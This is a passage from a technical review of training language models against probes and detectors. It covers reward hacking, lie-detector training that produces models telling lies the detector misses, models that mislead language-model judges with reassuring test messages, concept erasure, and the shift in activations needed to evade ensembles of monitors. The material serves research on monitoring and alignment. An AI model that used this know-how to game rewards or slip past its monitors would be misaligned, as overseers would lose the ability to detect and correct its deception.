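Hallucinations fell by 58% in the main result, but most of the reduction came from corrections made while the model was answering. Training made the model's unaided answers 10% less likely to contain hallucinations. Inserting corrections as the model wrote added another 35 percentage points, and seems to have done so by making the rest of the answer more careful. Fixing or retracting the flagged claims themselves added the last 13. These figures also depend on generating 32 possible corrections and choosing the one that the probes scored highest. The original model reduced hallucinations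 by about 31% when it used the same monitoring system and inserted its own corrections, so much of the benefit didn't require training against a probe.

Prasad and colleagues looked for signs that the model had found an easier way to earn reward. The trained model made about as many factual claims per answer as the original (63.4 compared with 63.6), so it hadn't reduced errors by saying less. They also used the reward probes to choose the best of 32 corrections, once with the original model's activations and once with the trained model's. The success rates were almost identical, so the probes were still usable after training, at least in the one seed they tested.

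These results are encouraging, but Gemini provided the labels for the probes and also did the final evaluation. A model that learned to exploit Gemini's mistakes would look better to both the probes and the evaluation, although the researchers also checked samples by hand. The researchers all work at Goodfire AI, an interpretability company with a commercial interest in showing that rewards based on internal features work.

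Frozen scoring also has drawbacks. The developer has to run a second model, and the probe can't use information that exists only in the trained model's activations. If the trained model learns a new form of deception whose text the frozen copy represents as harmless, the probe would miss it, even though the trained model's own activations might reveal it.

### When the unwanted behaviour still pays

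A penalty can fail even if the model does nothing to evade it, simply because the behaviour earns more than an honest attempt. Suppose a correct answer or a successful hack earns *C*, and a flagged response loses *wC*. The detector flags a share *r* of hacks and a share *f* of honest answers, and honest attempts succeed with probability *q*. The average rewards are then

hack: C(1 − wr),  honest attempt: C(q − wf).

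Honesty pays better if

w(r − f) > 1 − q.

In the programming task, Wong and colleagues estimated that honest attempts succeeded about 35% of the time when hacking began, so w(r − f) had to exceed 0.65 for honesty to earn more reward than hacking. Their penalty equalled the reward for a correct answer, so *w* was 1. A detector that is right 90% of the time on both kinds of response has r − f = 0.8, which is high enough. In a test before training, the probe trained on deception flagged 51% of hacks and 10% of other responses. Its r − f was only 0.41, so hacking earned more reward from the beginning.

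Doubling the penalty would have raised 0.41 to 0.82 and made honesty earn more reward than hacking on average. Larger penalties reduced hacking in the experiments, but they also encouraged drift and sometimes made the model degenerate. Easier problems help by raising *q*. When the researchers replaced problems that the original model solved 20% of the time with ones it solved 49% of the time, the share of unmonitored runs that learned to hack fell from 100% to 60%. The formula alone can't explain this drop, because hacking always earns the most reward when there is no penalty. More frequent rewards for honest solutions probably also made the model less likely to discover the hack and build on it.

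The inequality treats *r* as fixed, but a model that writes its own responses can find versions of a behaviour that the detector misses. Wong and colleagues compared their real monitors with simulated ones that made random mistakes. The simulated monitors prevented hacking and preserved programming skill at least as well as real monitors of the same or higher accuracy. Random mistakes have no pattern for the model to exploit, whereas a probe may consistently miss hacks written in a certain style.

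Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, give a clear example of training against one direction. They built a dataset of 65,000 conversations, each with a truthful and a deceptive response, and trained a logistic-regression lie detector on 5% of it. The detector read a single direction in the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B. They then simulated human reviewers who preferred lies unless the detector flagged them. An undetected lie was worth 2 points, the truth 1 and a detected lie −1. With these values, reviewers had a 73% chance of preferring an undetected lie to the truth. The researchers' formula gives a 12% chance for a detected lie, though they report 5%.

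Cundy and Gleave used the resulting preference pairs to train the language model in two ways. One was DPO, which trains the model directly on the pairs. The other was reinforcement learning, in which a reward model trained on the pairs scored the language model's new responses. The detector never read the activations of the language model being trained, so everything that model learned about the detector came through the preference labels.

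If the detector catches a share *r* of lies, the average lie is worth 2(1 − r) − r = 2 − 3r points, which is less than the truth's 1 point whenever *r* exceeds a third. Yet when the detector caught less than about 70% of lies, reinforcement learning produced models that gave deceptive responses more than 85% of the time. The reward model had learned to recognise the kinds of lie that went undetected, and the language model learned to tell those lies. At higher detection rates the models were honest, probably because undetected lies were too rare for the reward model to learn their pattern.

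Models trained with DPO gave deceptive responses less than 25% of the time at realistic detection rates. They learned from the same labels, but only on existing pairs of responses, so they couldn't try new lies and get feedback on them. The safer result seems to come from limited exploration rather than a better incentive, since the labels still favoured undetected lies.

Cundy and Gleave also varied how strongly training kept the model close to a reference model. Reinforcement learning often includes a KL penalty, which subtracts from the reward β times a measure of the difference between the two models' probabilities for text. If the trained model is e²⁰ times as likely as the reference model to give a certain response, that response loses 20β points. The loss is 2 points when β is 0.1, which is more than the 1-point advantage of an undetected lie over the truth, but only 0.02 points when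 β is 0.001.

The experiments followed this pattern. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, deception fell towards zero as β increased. When β was below 0.05, around 90% of responses were undetected lies. When it was 0.001, every response used the same template: a note about responding with caution, followed by vague "initial reports" about the topic. β had much less effect when the detector caught about 90% of lies.

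The models had mostly learned to keep their lies below the detector's threshold, but the scores still partly distinguished lies from truthful responses. In one run, 93% of responses were lies, and nearly all of these scored below the threshold, but many scored well above truthful responses. A lower threshold would have caught those lies but also caused more false alarms. The scores were computed from the original model's activations, so they don't show whether the trained model still represented its lies the same way.

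A KL penalty on text doesn't directly limit changes to a model's activations, since models with the same outputs can have different activations. It may limit them indirectly because most large changes affect the text, but a developer who wants to keep using a probe still has to test it on the trained model.

Wong and colleagues tried combining these lessons on two other tasks. They lowered the probe's threshold, used easier examples and dropped flagged responses instead of penalising them. In a medical task that partly rewarded agreement with patients' mistaken diagnoses, the changes lowered the hacking rate by 22 percentage points compared with runs without a monitor, to the level of runs without the loophole. Even a poor detector can therefore sometimes help, since the probe's AUC was only 0.65 and it flagged almost half of the harmless responses.

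The same approach worked less well for biographies, where the model earned extra reward by inventing details. It lowered hacking by only 9 points. The probe detected 68% of invented details in its test data, but only about 30% of those that emerged during training. A machine-learning conference abstract titled *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* claimed that better designs had cut hacking from 70–100% to 0% in these tasks. The full paper says only that some designs returned hacking to its level before training, which fits the biography result better.

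### When the probe comes from other training runs

One of Wong and colleagues' experiments comes close to testing whether a detector from one set of runs works on another. They trained a new probe on responses from the original model and from three runs that had learned to hack. Its AUC on test responses was 0.983. They then restarted training with the probe as a penalty, using the same three seeds and seven new ones.

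The probe suppressed hacking on both the three original seeds and the seven new ones, but the models' activations changed differently. The average drift was 0.00 on the original seeds (95% confidence interval −0.01 to 0.01) and −0.32 on the new ones (−0.36 to −0.27). The probe's scores therefore fell on the new seeds even though the models mostly didn't learn to hack.

In these runs, the seed controlled the order of the programming problems and other random choices in reinforcement learning, but not the probe's initial weights. Perhaps the order of the problems affects which hacks a model tries, and the probe had already been trained on the kinds that arose on the original three seeds. The hacks can't have matched exactly, since the penalty would have changed training as soon as the probe flagged a response. According to an appendix, the programming problems also overlapped with those used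 to train the probe, which could have made it more effective on both groups of seeds than it would be on new problems.

One group had only three runs, so the result needs repeating, but it shows why a developer should test a training penalty on several new runs. A developer who used only the original seeds would have concluded that the penalty left the activations unchanged. The probe's scores declined on the new seeds, but a developer who measured only hacking would have missed this because the hacking results were favourable there too.

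A second detector doesn't always provide an independent check either. When Wong and colleagues penalised responses flagged by a language-model judge instead of a probe, the judge's accuracy fell by 43% in the first three runs. The accuracy of three other language models not used in training fell by 30–34%. The trained model had learned to add explanations and reassuring test messages that misled all four. Text that evades one detector can therefore evade others, even when the detectors don't share any activations.

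There seems to be no published experiment that trains a model against an SAE latent from one seed and then tests the corresponding latents from other seeds. Cundy and Gleave tried a lie detector based on SAE latents, but it was generally less accurate than their activation-based detector, and they didn't compare SAE seeds. A direct test would train several SAEs on the original model, penalise a latent from one of them, and compare the result with an unpenalised run, using a measure of the behaviour that doesn't depend on any of the SAEs. Suppose the behaviour continued despite the penalty. If only the penalised latent stopped activating, the other SAEs could still detect the behaviour. If all the matching latents stopped activating, their agreement across seeds would have given no protection.

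## Can a penalty cover every linear direction at once?

For a concept that is either present or absent, a penalty can act on every linear probe at a layer by targeting the difference between the mean activations with and without the concept, which all those probes depend on. If the two means are equal, logistic regression can't learn anything useful about the concept from those activations, whatever its seed. But the concept can still be detectable by nonlinear probes, at other layers or in new data, and equalising the means can damage related concepts.

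### Training against an adversary that keeps learning

A simpler idea is to keep retraining the probe as the model changes. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tried this with small networks that classified tweets. An encoder turned each tweet into a vector, and a classifier used the vector to predict, for example, whether the tweet had originally contained positive or negative emoji. A second classifier, the adversary, tried to predict the author's race, gender or age from the same vector. The adversary learned throughout training, while the encoder learned to minimise

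task loss − λ × adversary's loss.

In the emoji experiment, the adversary's accuracy at predicting race fell to 49.0%, no better than guessing between two equally common groups. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier with the same design on the same tweets. It reached 56.0%, and 59.7% on tweets the encoder had never seen. When the encoder was trained without an adversary, the classifier's accuracy was 64.5%, so adversarial training had removed some of the information about race, but much less than one would infer from the adversary's accuracy. This is possibly because the encoder kept changing while the adversary was learning, whereas the new classifier could learn from fixed vectors.

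For race, neither a larger adversary nor a larger λ helped, and setting λ to 5 stopped the network from learning the main task. The new classifier scored 57.4% when the network trained against two adversaries with different initial weights, 56.5% with three and 54.8% with five. With ten, the network again failed to learn the main task.

Different runs also left some of the same information behind. Elazar and Goldberg repeated the single-adversary experiment with ten seeds and trained ten new classifiers. At least nine of the ten correctly identified the author's group for 776 of roughly 10,000 tweets. If each classifier had been right 60% of the time and their errors had been unrelated, that number would have been about 460. Tweets that the classifiers consistently agreed on also contained rarer words than tweets that split them evenly. These words may have appeared too rarely in training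 for the encoder to learn to remove the information they carried.

### Removing one direction after another

Iterative nullspace projection removes a concept from activations without training the model. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, describe the procedure:

1. Train a linear probe to detect the concept.
2. Remove the component along the probe's direction from every activation.
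3. Train another probe on the results and repeat until no probe does better than guessing.

They tested it on word vectors for the 7,500 words most strongly associated with men, the 7,500 most strongly associated with women and 7,500 neutral words. A linear classifier's accuracy at telling the male and female words apart fell from 100% to 49.3% after 35 rounds.

The procedure can take many rounds because the best probe direction often isn't the one along which the concept moves the activations. In the earlier example, the concept adds *s* to the first entry of (n + s, n), and the best probe direction is (0.71, −0.71). Suppose *s* is 2 when the concept is present and −2 when it is absent, both equally often. Removing the component along the probe's direction leaves

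(n + s/2, n + s/2),

so both entries still contain information about the concept. The next probe uses (0.71, 0.71), and removing that component leaves (0, 0). Two rounds have erased the concept, but they have also erased *n*.

### What all linear probes depend on

Comparing the mean activations of the classes avoids this search. *LEACE* (least-squares concept erasure, 2023) proves that no linear predictor can do better than a constant prediction if and only if every class has the same mean activation. The result holds for every convex loss, including the logistic loss used to train most linear probes.

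Consider a linear predictor w·a + b and the examples in one class, whose activations have mean μ. The average prediction for this class is w·μ + b, so by Jensen's inequality

average of L(w·a + b) ≥ L(w·μ + b),

where *L* is the loss for that class. If every class has the same mean, w·μ + b is the same number for all of them. A predictor that ignores the activation and always returns this number therefore has a loss at least as low as the original predictor's. No choice of *w* can beat the best constant.

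For the converse, suppose the means differ and consider logistic regression with two classes. Let π be the share of examples with the concept, μ₁ their mean activation and μ₀ the mean of the rest. The best constant predictor assigns every example the probability π. The gradient for one example is (p − y)a, as before, so the average gradient at this point is

π(1 − π)(μ₀ − μ₁).

This is not zero, so a small change to *w* lowers the loss, and a linear predictor can beat the constant.

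### Why one projection is enough

With two classes, the means differ only along μ₁ − μ₀. Removing that component from every activation makes the means equal, so one projection is enough. With *k* classes, the differences between the means span at most *k* − 1 dimensions. *LEACE* uses this to erase 18 parts of speech from the activations of BERT, an early language model, by removing 17 dimensions. Twenty rounds of iterative nullspace projection removed 360 dimensions, but a probe could still do better than guessing the most common class.

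*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports a similar comparison for gender in word vectors. One projection along the difference in means prevented linear classification about as well as 35 rounds of the iterative method, and it changed the nearest neighbours of randomly chosen words less. But the iterative method did better on one test of stereotyped associations.

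In the example, the difference in means is (4, 0). Projecting it out turns (n + s, n) into (0, n), which erases the concept but keeps *n* in the second entry. The method in *LEACE* makes an even smaller change. It estimates the concept's contribution with the best linear probe, then subtracts that estimate along the difference in means. With δ = μ₁ − μ₀, μ the mean of all the activations and Σ their covariance matrix, the new activation is

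a′ = a − δ × [δᵀΣ⁻¹(a − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ].

In the example, this gives (n, n), so the method has removed *s* and nothing else.

### Turning the difference in means into a penalty

A developer could apply the theorem during training by minimising

total loss = task loss + λ |μ₁ − μ₀|²,

where the means come from the current model's activations on labelled examples. The average scores of the two classes along a direction *u* of length one differ by u·(μ₁ − μ₀), which is never larger than |μ₁ − μ₀|. The penalty thus limits the gap for every linear probe at that layer, including probes that nobody has trained. If the model moves the concept to another direction, the penalty follows. In the earlier flattened-probe example, penalising a single probe left the means 2.4 apart, so this penalty would still have a value of 2.4², or 5.76, and would keep pushing them together.

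The simple version has a loophole. If the model divides all its activations by 10, the penalty falls by a factor of 100, but every probe still ranks the texts in the same order. Later normalisation steps might undo the change in scale, so the model's outputs could stay almost the same. Measuring the difference relative to the spread within the classes closes this loophole:

D² = (μ₁ − μ₀)ᵀ S⁻¹ (μ₁ − μ₀),

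where *S* is the covariance matrix within each class. For normally distributed classes with this covariance, the earlier formula gives the best linear probe an AUC of Φ(D/√2), which is 0.76 when *D* is 1.

Estimating the means accurately takes many examples. Suppose the activations have 768 dimensions and independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 in each. With *n* examples per class, the squared error in the estimated difference averages 768 × 2/n. With 100 examples per class, this is 15.4, so the error has a length of about 3.9, almost as large as the true difference of 4 in the flattened-probe example. With 10,000 per class, the length falls to about 0.4. A typical training batch contains far fewer examples, so the developer would have to combine estimates from many batches while the model kept changing.

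The penalty therefore depends on the labelled examples and the layer, but not on a probe's seed. It is largely untested on language models. *LEACE* suggests training with erasure as a next step, but leaves open whether a model trained this way would encode the concept nonlinearly instead.

### What can survive when the means are equal

A concept can be easy to read even when the means are equal. Suppose activations with the concept are (1, 1) or (−1, −1), equally often, and activations without it are (1, −1) or (−1, 1). Both means are (0, 0), so no linear predictor can beat a constant. But the next layer can compute

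|a₁ + a₂|,

which is 2 when the concept is present and 0 when it is absent. A linear probe at that layer would detect it perfectly.

Real representations contain a lot of nonlinear information. After Ravfogel and colleagues reduced a linear classifier to guessing, a small neural network still recovered a word's gender association with 85.0% accuracy. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026), He, Li and colleagues found the same pattern in four image models. They used the method from *LEACE* to erase facial attributes from the models' representations of photographs, then trained new probes to detect those attributes. On the data used for erasure, linear probes had an AUC of exactly 0.5. On new photographs, average AUCs were 0.538 to 0.554 for linear probes and 0.863 to 0.903 for small neural networks, depending on the model.

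As He and colleagues point out, a linear score can have an AUC other than 0.5 even when the class means are equal. Suppose every harmless text scores 0 along some direction, while 90% of harmful texts score 1 and the other 10% score −9. Both classes have a mean of 0, yet a threshold of 0.5 catches 90% of the harmful texts with no false alarms. Logistic regression would not choose this direction, because the large errors on the texts scoring −9 outweigh the benefit on the others. But a detector built before training might already use it.

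Erasing the concept at several layers can catch information that becomes linear later. *LEACE* does this one layer at a time, starting with the first, because changing one layer's activations also changes the activations after it. Erasing parts of speech at every layer of LLaMA 7B, an early Meta language model, increased its prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Removing random subspaces of the same size left the error at 0.69. Parts of speech are unusually important for predicting text, so erasing a narrower concept might do less harm. Even with erasure at several layers, the model could decode a nonlinearly encoded concept and use it before the next erasure.

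### Damage to correlated concepts

*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) shows that a probe can rely on a correlated feature even when the concept's own features are enough for perfect accuracy. Suppose the first entry of an activation represents a concept and the second represents the text's topic. Activations with the concept are (1, 1) and (3, −1), and those without it are (−1, −1) and (−3, 1). The first entry separates the classes perfectly, and the nearest points are 1 away from the boundary. A probe along (0.71, 0.71) also separates them perfectly, but every point is 1.41 away from its boundary. Training that favours the widest margin will produce this second probe, even though half of its squared length comes from the topic entry.

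Removing the probe's direction then corrupts the topic information. It turns (1, 1) into (0, 0) and (3, −1) into (2, −2), so a classifier that uses only the second entry can no longer identify the first text's topic.

To test whether this happens in practice, Kumar and colleagues trained classifiers that didn't use the concept. In one task, the classifier had to decide whether one sentence contradicted another, and the concept was the presence of negation words such as "never". Erasing a concept that a classifier doesn't use should leave its accuracy unchanged. But whenever the concept and the task were correlated, iterative nullspace projection eventually reduced this classifier's accuracy to chance. It also lowered accuracy to below 60% on two tasks that used tweets. In a synthetic dataset, stopping the projection as soon as accuracy dropped could leave the classifier more dependent on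 the concept than before.

Adversarial training failed differently, by removing only part of the concept. The adversary's accuracy was also hard to interpret. If the concept and the task label agree in 80% of examples, the features needed for the task predict the concept with 80% accuracy, even if nothing else about the concept remains. So when an adversary stops improving at 80%, we can't tell from its accuracy whether erasure has succeeded.

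The difference in means can pick up correlated features too, but balancing the examples can fix this. In the example with two entries, if 90% of the activations with the concept are (1, 1) and 90% of those without it are (−1, −1), the difference in means is (2.4, 1.6), which includes the topic. If all four activations are equally common, the difference is (4, 0), with no topic component. Balancing doesn't change the probe with the widest margin, because repeating an example never changes the margin.

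If the correlation remains, some damage is unavoidable. He and colleagues demonstrate this with chest X-rays. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the concept to erase was the presence of a chest tube, which doctors use to treat the condition. About 88% of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without one. Suppose a score averages 1 for images with a collapsed lung and 0 for the rest, whether or not there is a tube. Its average is then about 0.88 for images with a tube and 0.11 for those without. Erasure requires these two averages to be equal, so it has to either remove the score's information about the lung or make the score depend on the tube among patients with the same diagnosis.

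In the experiment, erasing the tube lowered a linear probe's AUC for a collapsed lung from 0.907 to 0.731. A small neural network's AUC fell by only 0.021, so most of the information about the lung remained in nonlinear form. Among patients with the same diagnosis, the better of a linear probe and a neural network could still detect the tube with an AUC of 0.771.

He and colleagues then equalised the means for images with and without a tube within each diagnosis. The linear probe for a collapsed lung recovered to 0.865, while the AUC for detecting the tube within a diagnosis was almost unchanged, at 0.767. With this method, however, the diagnosis can still indicate whether a tube is likely to be present.

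A penalty on harmful intent would create a similar conflict if most of the harmful examples were about chemistry and most of the harmless ones weren't. Equalising the two groups' means would weaken or distort the model's linear representation of chemistry. Comparing harmful and harmless requests on the same topics should avoid much of this damage.

### Controlling directions during training

Researchers have also tried to fix a concept's direction in advance. *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations* (2025) describes a small network whose training reserved one dimension for the colour red. All 60 runs produced the intended arrangement, so red's position no longer depended on the seed. Deleting the weights connected to that dimension removed red, but it also increased the error on other colours, especially those most similar to red. A language model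 has many more concepts to separate, and the operator of an existing model can't choose how its original training arranged them.

In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) applied a penalty to several directions in Llama 3.1 8B to prevent emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. They wanted the model to learn to give incorrect financial advice without the wider misalignment.

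They used an existing SAE at layer 20 to find the latents whose average activation differed most between the original model and a misaligned one. They then steered both models along each candidate's decoder vector. They selected a latent only if steering in one direction made the original model more misaligned and steering in the opposite direction made the misaligned model less so. This is stronger evidence than a difference in activation alone, because it shows that the latent's direction can influence the behaviour.

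During fine-tuning, they compared each selected latent's activation with its activation in a frozen copy of the original model. For a latent that increases with misalignment, the penalty was

max(0, z_current − z_original)²,

with the signs reversed for a latent that decreases. The penalty was zero unless fine-tuning moved the latent in the harmful direction.

Averaged over six kinds of fine-tuning data and two seeds, a strong penalty reduced emergent misalignment by 93% compared with no penalty. Incoherent responses rose by 2.72 percentage points, and performance on the intended task, which was to give bad advice, fell by 4.14%. The model therefore kept most of the narrow behaviour while largely avoiding broader misalignment.

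But the misalignment returned with longer fine-tuning. Ustaomeroglu and Qu found evidence consistent with the model using other features or layers instead of the penalised ones. Their set of latents covered several directions but stayed fixed, so the penalty couldn't respond to changes elsewhere. They also used one existing SAE for the main experiments, so the results don't show whether latents from an SAE trained with another seed would have worked equally well.

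A penalty on the difference in means would respond if misalignment moved to new linear directions at layer 20, but not if it moved to another layer or became nonlinear. It would also need labelled examples of misaligned behaviour from the start, perhaps written by a model that was already misaligned. Because the penalty acts on all linear probes at that layer, even a linear detector kept out of training could stop flagging misalignment, whether or not the misalignment had stopped.

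## How much protection do ensembles of runs and of methods add?

Ensembles protect against mistakes that their members don't share. Repeating an extraction with new seeds can cancel errors that arise by chance, but not errors that come from the labels, the training texts or the model, because those are the same in every run. Detectors that work in different ways usually share fewer mistakes, though often more than their designs suggest. The protection also depends on how an operator combines the scores.

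### Averaging scores or combining alarms

The simplest rule is to average. For *k* linear probes, the average score is

(1/k) Σ (wᵢ·a + bᵢ) = w̄·a + b̄,

where w̄ and b̄ are the averages of the probes' weights and offsets. The result is another linear probe. Its direction may be a better estimate than any of the originals, but it is still a single direction, and a penalty on it constrains the model along only one line.

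Suppose one detector reads the first entry of an activation and another reads the second, each with a threshold of 2.5. The activation (4, 4) sets off both, and their average score is 4. If fine-tuning changes the activation to (6, −6), the average falls to 0 even though the first detector's score rises to 6. An operator who raises the alarm whenever either detector fires would still catch the new activation.

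Wehner and Fritz averaged probabilities instead of raw scores, which limits how far one probe can lower the result, but also how far one can raise it. If one of ten probes gives a probability of 0.999 and the others give 0.01, the average is about 0.11.

A training penalty can keep the constraints separate too. If detector *i* has the score sᵢ and the threshold τᵢ, the penalty

Σ max(0, sᵢ − τᵢ)

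reaches zero only when every score is at or below its threshold. A very low score on one detector can't make up for a high score on another.

### How far a shift has to go

Let u₁ to uₖ be *k* directions of length one, with the same cosine ρ between every pair. We want the shortest shift that lowers all *k* scores by *m*. Let *U* be the sum of the directions. Its dot product with any one of them is 1 + (k − 1)ρ, so its squared length is k[1 + (k − 1)ρ].

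A shift that lowers every score by *m* lowers the sum of the scores by *km*, which takes a length of at least km/|U|. Going straight back along *U* achieves this minimum and lowers every score equally. The shortest shift therefore has length

km/|U| = m√(k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)).

With two detectors, this is the earlier result, m√(2/(1 + ρ)). The table gives the length as a multiple of *m*, the shift needed for a single detector.

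| Cosine between detectors | 2 detectors | 5 detectors | 10 detectors | 100 detectors | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.35 | 1.89 | 2.29 | 3.03 | 3.16 |
| 0.25 | 1.26 | 1.58 | 1.75 | 1.97 | 2.00 |
| 0.50 | 1.15 | 1.29 | 1.35 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 0.71 | 1.08 | 1.14 | 1.16 | 1.18 | 1.19 |

Evading ten detectors with pairwise cosines of 0.71, just above the usual cut-off for matching SAE latents, requires a shift only 16% longer than evading one. Adding ninety more detectors barely changes this. Evading ten toxicity probes with pairwise cosines of 0.25, the average that Wehner and Fritz found, would require a shift 75% longer than evading one.

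The limit is m/√ρ because the detectors share a component. As the number of detectors grows, their average approaches a common direction *c*, and each detector has a cosine of √ρ with it. A shift of −(m/√ρ)c lowers every score by *m*, including the scores of detectors not yet trained. This is a problem if *c* represents something that only accompanied the concept in the labelled examples, because the model can then pass every detector and keep the concept. If *c* represents the concept itself, the smallest shift that gets the model past all the detectors removes the concept's signal.

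The formula doesn't show that combining alarms is better than averaging, because lowering the average score by *m* takes a shift of the same length. The two rules differ when the detectors start from different scores. If two detectors score an activation at 6 and 1, and the threshold is 2.5, the average has to fall by only 1 for the activation to pass, whereas the first detector's score has to fall by 3.5.

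### When averaging is enough

The earlier example of a flattened probe, in which the class means were 4 apart and a new probe could still reach an AUC of 0.955, shows when separate constraints matter. Now suppose a developer penalises *k* such probes, each with a cosine *c* of 0.8 to the best direction and ρ to one another. Removing the separation along all of them removes this share of the squared distance between the means:

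kc² / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

If the probes' errors are perpendicular to each other, ρ is 0.8², or 0.64, and ten probes remove about 95% of the squared distance between the means. The means are still 0.92 apart, and a new probe can reach an AUC of 0.74. If the probes share most of their error, so that ρ is 0.9, ten probes remove only 70% of the squared distance. The means are then 2.18 apart, and a new probe reaches an AUC of 0.94, which is only slightly lower than after flattening a single probe.

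In both cases, flattening only the average of the ten directions leaves exactly the same distance as flattening all ten, because the part of the best direction that the ten probes cover lies along their average. Averaging is enough when the runs give noisy estimates of one signal. But separate constraints matter when the concept has several carriers, as in the example with two entries, because the model can trade one carrier off against another.

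### The cost in false alarms

Raising the alarm whenever any detector fires produces more false alarms. If ten detectors each flag 1% of harmless texts and their errors are independent, together they flag

1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 9.6%.

If the detectors all flag the same harmless texts, the combined false-positive rate stays at 1%, but the extra detectors probably add little protection.

To keep the combined false-positive rate at 1% when errors are independent, the operator has to set each detector's threshold to flag only about 0.1% of harmless texts. If the detectors separate the classes by 4 standard deviations, as in the flattened-probe example before training, each one then catches 82% of harmful texts instead of 95%. The ensemble makes up for this if its members miss different texts. In the worst case, their false alarms are independent but they all miss the same harmful texts. The ensemble then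 misses 18% of harmful texts, while a single detector with the same overall false-positive rate would miss 5%.

Requiring two alarms is a compromise. With ten independent detectors, each with a 1% false-positive rate, at least two fire on only 0.4% of harmless texts. To get past this rule, a shift has to silence nine detectors instead of ten. At a cosine of 0.1, that reduces the length it needs only from 2.29m to 2.24m. But the two-alarm rule loses the main advantage of separate constraints, because if only one detector reads the carrier that the model is using, the operator will ignore its alarm.

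### Reward models from different seeds

The closest large test of seed diversity comes from reward models. A reward model usually computes its score with a linear layer on top of a language model's final activation *h*, so the reward is a score along one learned direction. Developers train it on pairs of responses, and the probability it assigns to a person preferring y⁺ over y⁻ is

σ(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)) = σ(w·(h⁺ − h⁻)).

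A reward model's final layer is trained as a logistic regression on the difference between two activations. Training also changes the layers below it, which stay frozen when training a probe, so each member of a reward-model ensemble has its own activations.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, separated the randomness of pretraining from that of fine-tuning. They pretrained five copies of T5, a Google language model, at each of three sizes, with a different seed for each copy's initial weights and sample of text. They fine-tuned each copy five times for each of three tasks, using new seeds, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful answers in a dialogue, and writing summaries consistent with the source.

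On held-out data from the training distribution, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. The largest models, with 3 billion parameters, averaged 71.4% accuracy on the Reddit task, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The models still ranked responses differently. When two of these models each chose the best of 16 summaries, they chose the same one 57% of the time if they shared a pretraining run and 40% of the time if they didn't. Random choices would agree about 6% of the time.

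A reward model also overrates the responses it selects. When one of the 3-billion-parameter models chose the best of 64 summaries, the average reward rose by 2.21 on its own scores, by 1.96 on the scores of models that shared its pretraining but not its fine-tuning seed, and by 1.68 on the scores of models with a different pretraining seed. Checking with a new fine-tuning seed therefore revealed less than half of the overestimate that checking with a new pretraining seed did.

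Eisenstein and colleagues had to put the rewards on a common scale before building ensembles, because adding a constant to every reward for a given prompt doesn't change a model's predicted preferences. If one model scores two responses at 1 and 2 and another scores them at 11 and 12, an ensemble that takes the minimum always uses the first model's score. The researchers added a term to the loss that kept the sum of the two rewards in each pair close to zero. Probes whose weight vectors differ in length pose a similar problem, which an operator can avoid by setting each probe's threshold separately.

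Each ensemble had five members. The researchers compared the mean, the median, the minimum, and the mean minus the standard deviation. Taking the minimum resembles raising the alarm when any detector fires, because one low reward can count against a response. They measured quality by how often a larger reward model preferred the chosen response to one from the starting model. When choosing the best of 64 summaries, single models won 85.3% of the time. Using the mean, ensembles that differed only in their fine-tuning seeds won 87.3%, and ensembles with different pretraining seeds won 90.0%. With the minimum, the ensembles with different pretraining seeds won 88.3%. The minimum did slightly better than the mean with the smallest models, but the cautious rules showed no general advantage.

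Reinforcement learning puts more pressure on a reward model than choosing among finished responses does. The next table shows the average reward that the larger model gave to Reddit summaries from a language model trained on either a single reward model or the mean of five. A smaller KL weight lets the language model move further from its starting point.

| Reward used in training | 220M parameters, KL weight 0.1 | 220M, KL weight 0.01 | 3B parameters, KL weight 0.1 | 3B, KL weight 0.01 |
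|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | −0.40 | −1.78 | 0.79 | 1.73 |
| Five fine-tuning seeds | −0.39 | −1.31 | 1.07 | 2.36 |
| Five pretraining seeds | −0.37 | −0.82 | 0.96 | 2.37 |

With the smallest reward models, weakening the KL penalty made the summaries worse, a sign that the language model was exploiting errors in the reward. Ensembles reduced the damage but didn't prevent it, and varying the pretraining seed helped more than varying the fine-tuning seed. With the largest reward models, both kinds of ensemble did much better than a single model, and the difference between them disappeared except when the researchers used the median, which gave 2.43 for pretraining seeds and 2.21 for fine-tuning seeds.

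The larger reward model was trained on the same human preferences as the ensembles, so it could have shared their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also used PaLM 2, another Google language model, to compare the responses. The comparisons confirmed that ensembles helped, but they also revealed more exploitation during reinforcement learning.

The ensemble couldn't correct errors that all its members shared. After training for helpfulness, about half of the responses contained lists, both for the ensemble and for three of its five members. Only about 8% of responses in the preference data did, whether people had preferred or rejected them. Training on the Reddit task doubled the length of the summaries, and training for consistency made summaries shorter and removed numbers from them. The researchers suggest that ensembles reflect uncertainty near the boundary between good and bad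 examples, but that their members can extrapolate in the same wrong way far from the training data. Reinforcement learning tends to push responses into those regions.

Coste and colleagues had been more optimistic about reward ensembles in an earlier study, but they used synthetic labels instead of human ones. Gleave and Irving had reported negative results, which they attributed to the ensemble members sharing a pretrained model. Later methods reduce the computing resources that reward ensembles need by training small add-on weights or averaging the models' weights, but they also vary only the fine-tuning.

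This matters for probes because a deployed model comes from only one pretraining run. Every probe on that model reads the same activations, so repeating the extraction is closer to changing the fine-tuning seed, and may add even less diversity. Text classifiers, by contrast, can be built on different pretrained models.

### Adversaries trained to differ

If different seeds don't produce enough diversity, a developer can train for it explicitly. Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021) tried this in *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training*, using the same general setting as Elazar and Goldberg, with adversaries trained to predict the race of a tweet's author. The task was to label tweets as happy or sad. In the training data, 80% of tweets in African American English were happy and 80% of those in Standard American English were sad, so a network could lower its loss by relying on dialect.

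The researchers used three adversaries, each of which first converted the network's vector into a vector of its own. They added a term to the adversaries' loss,

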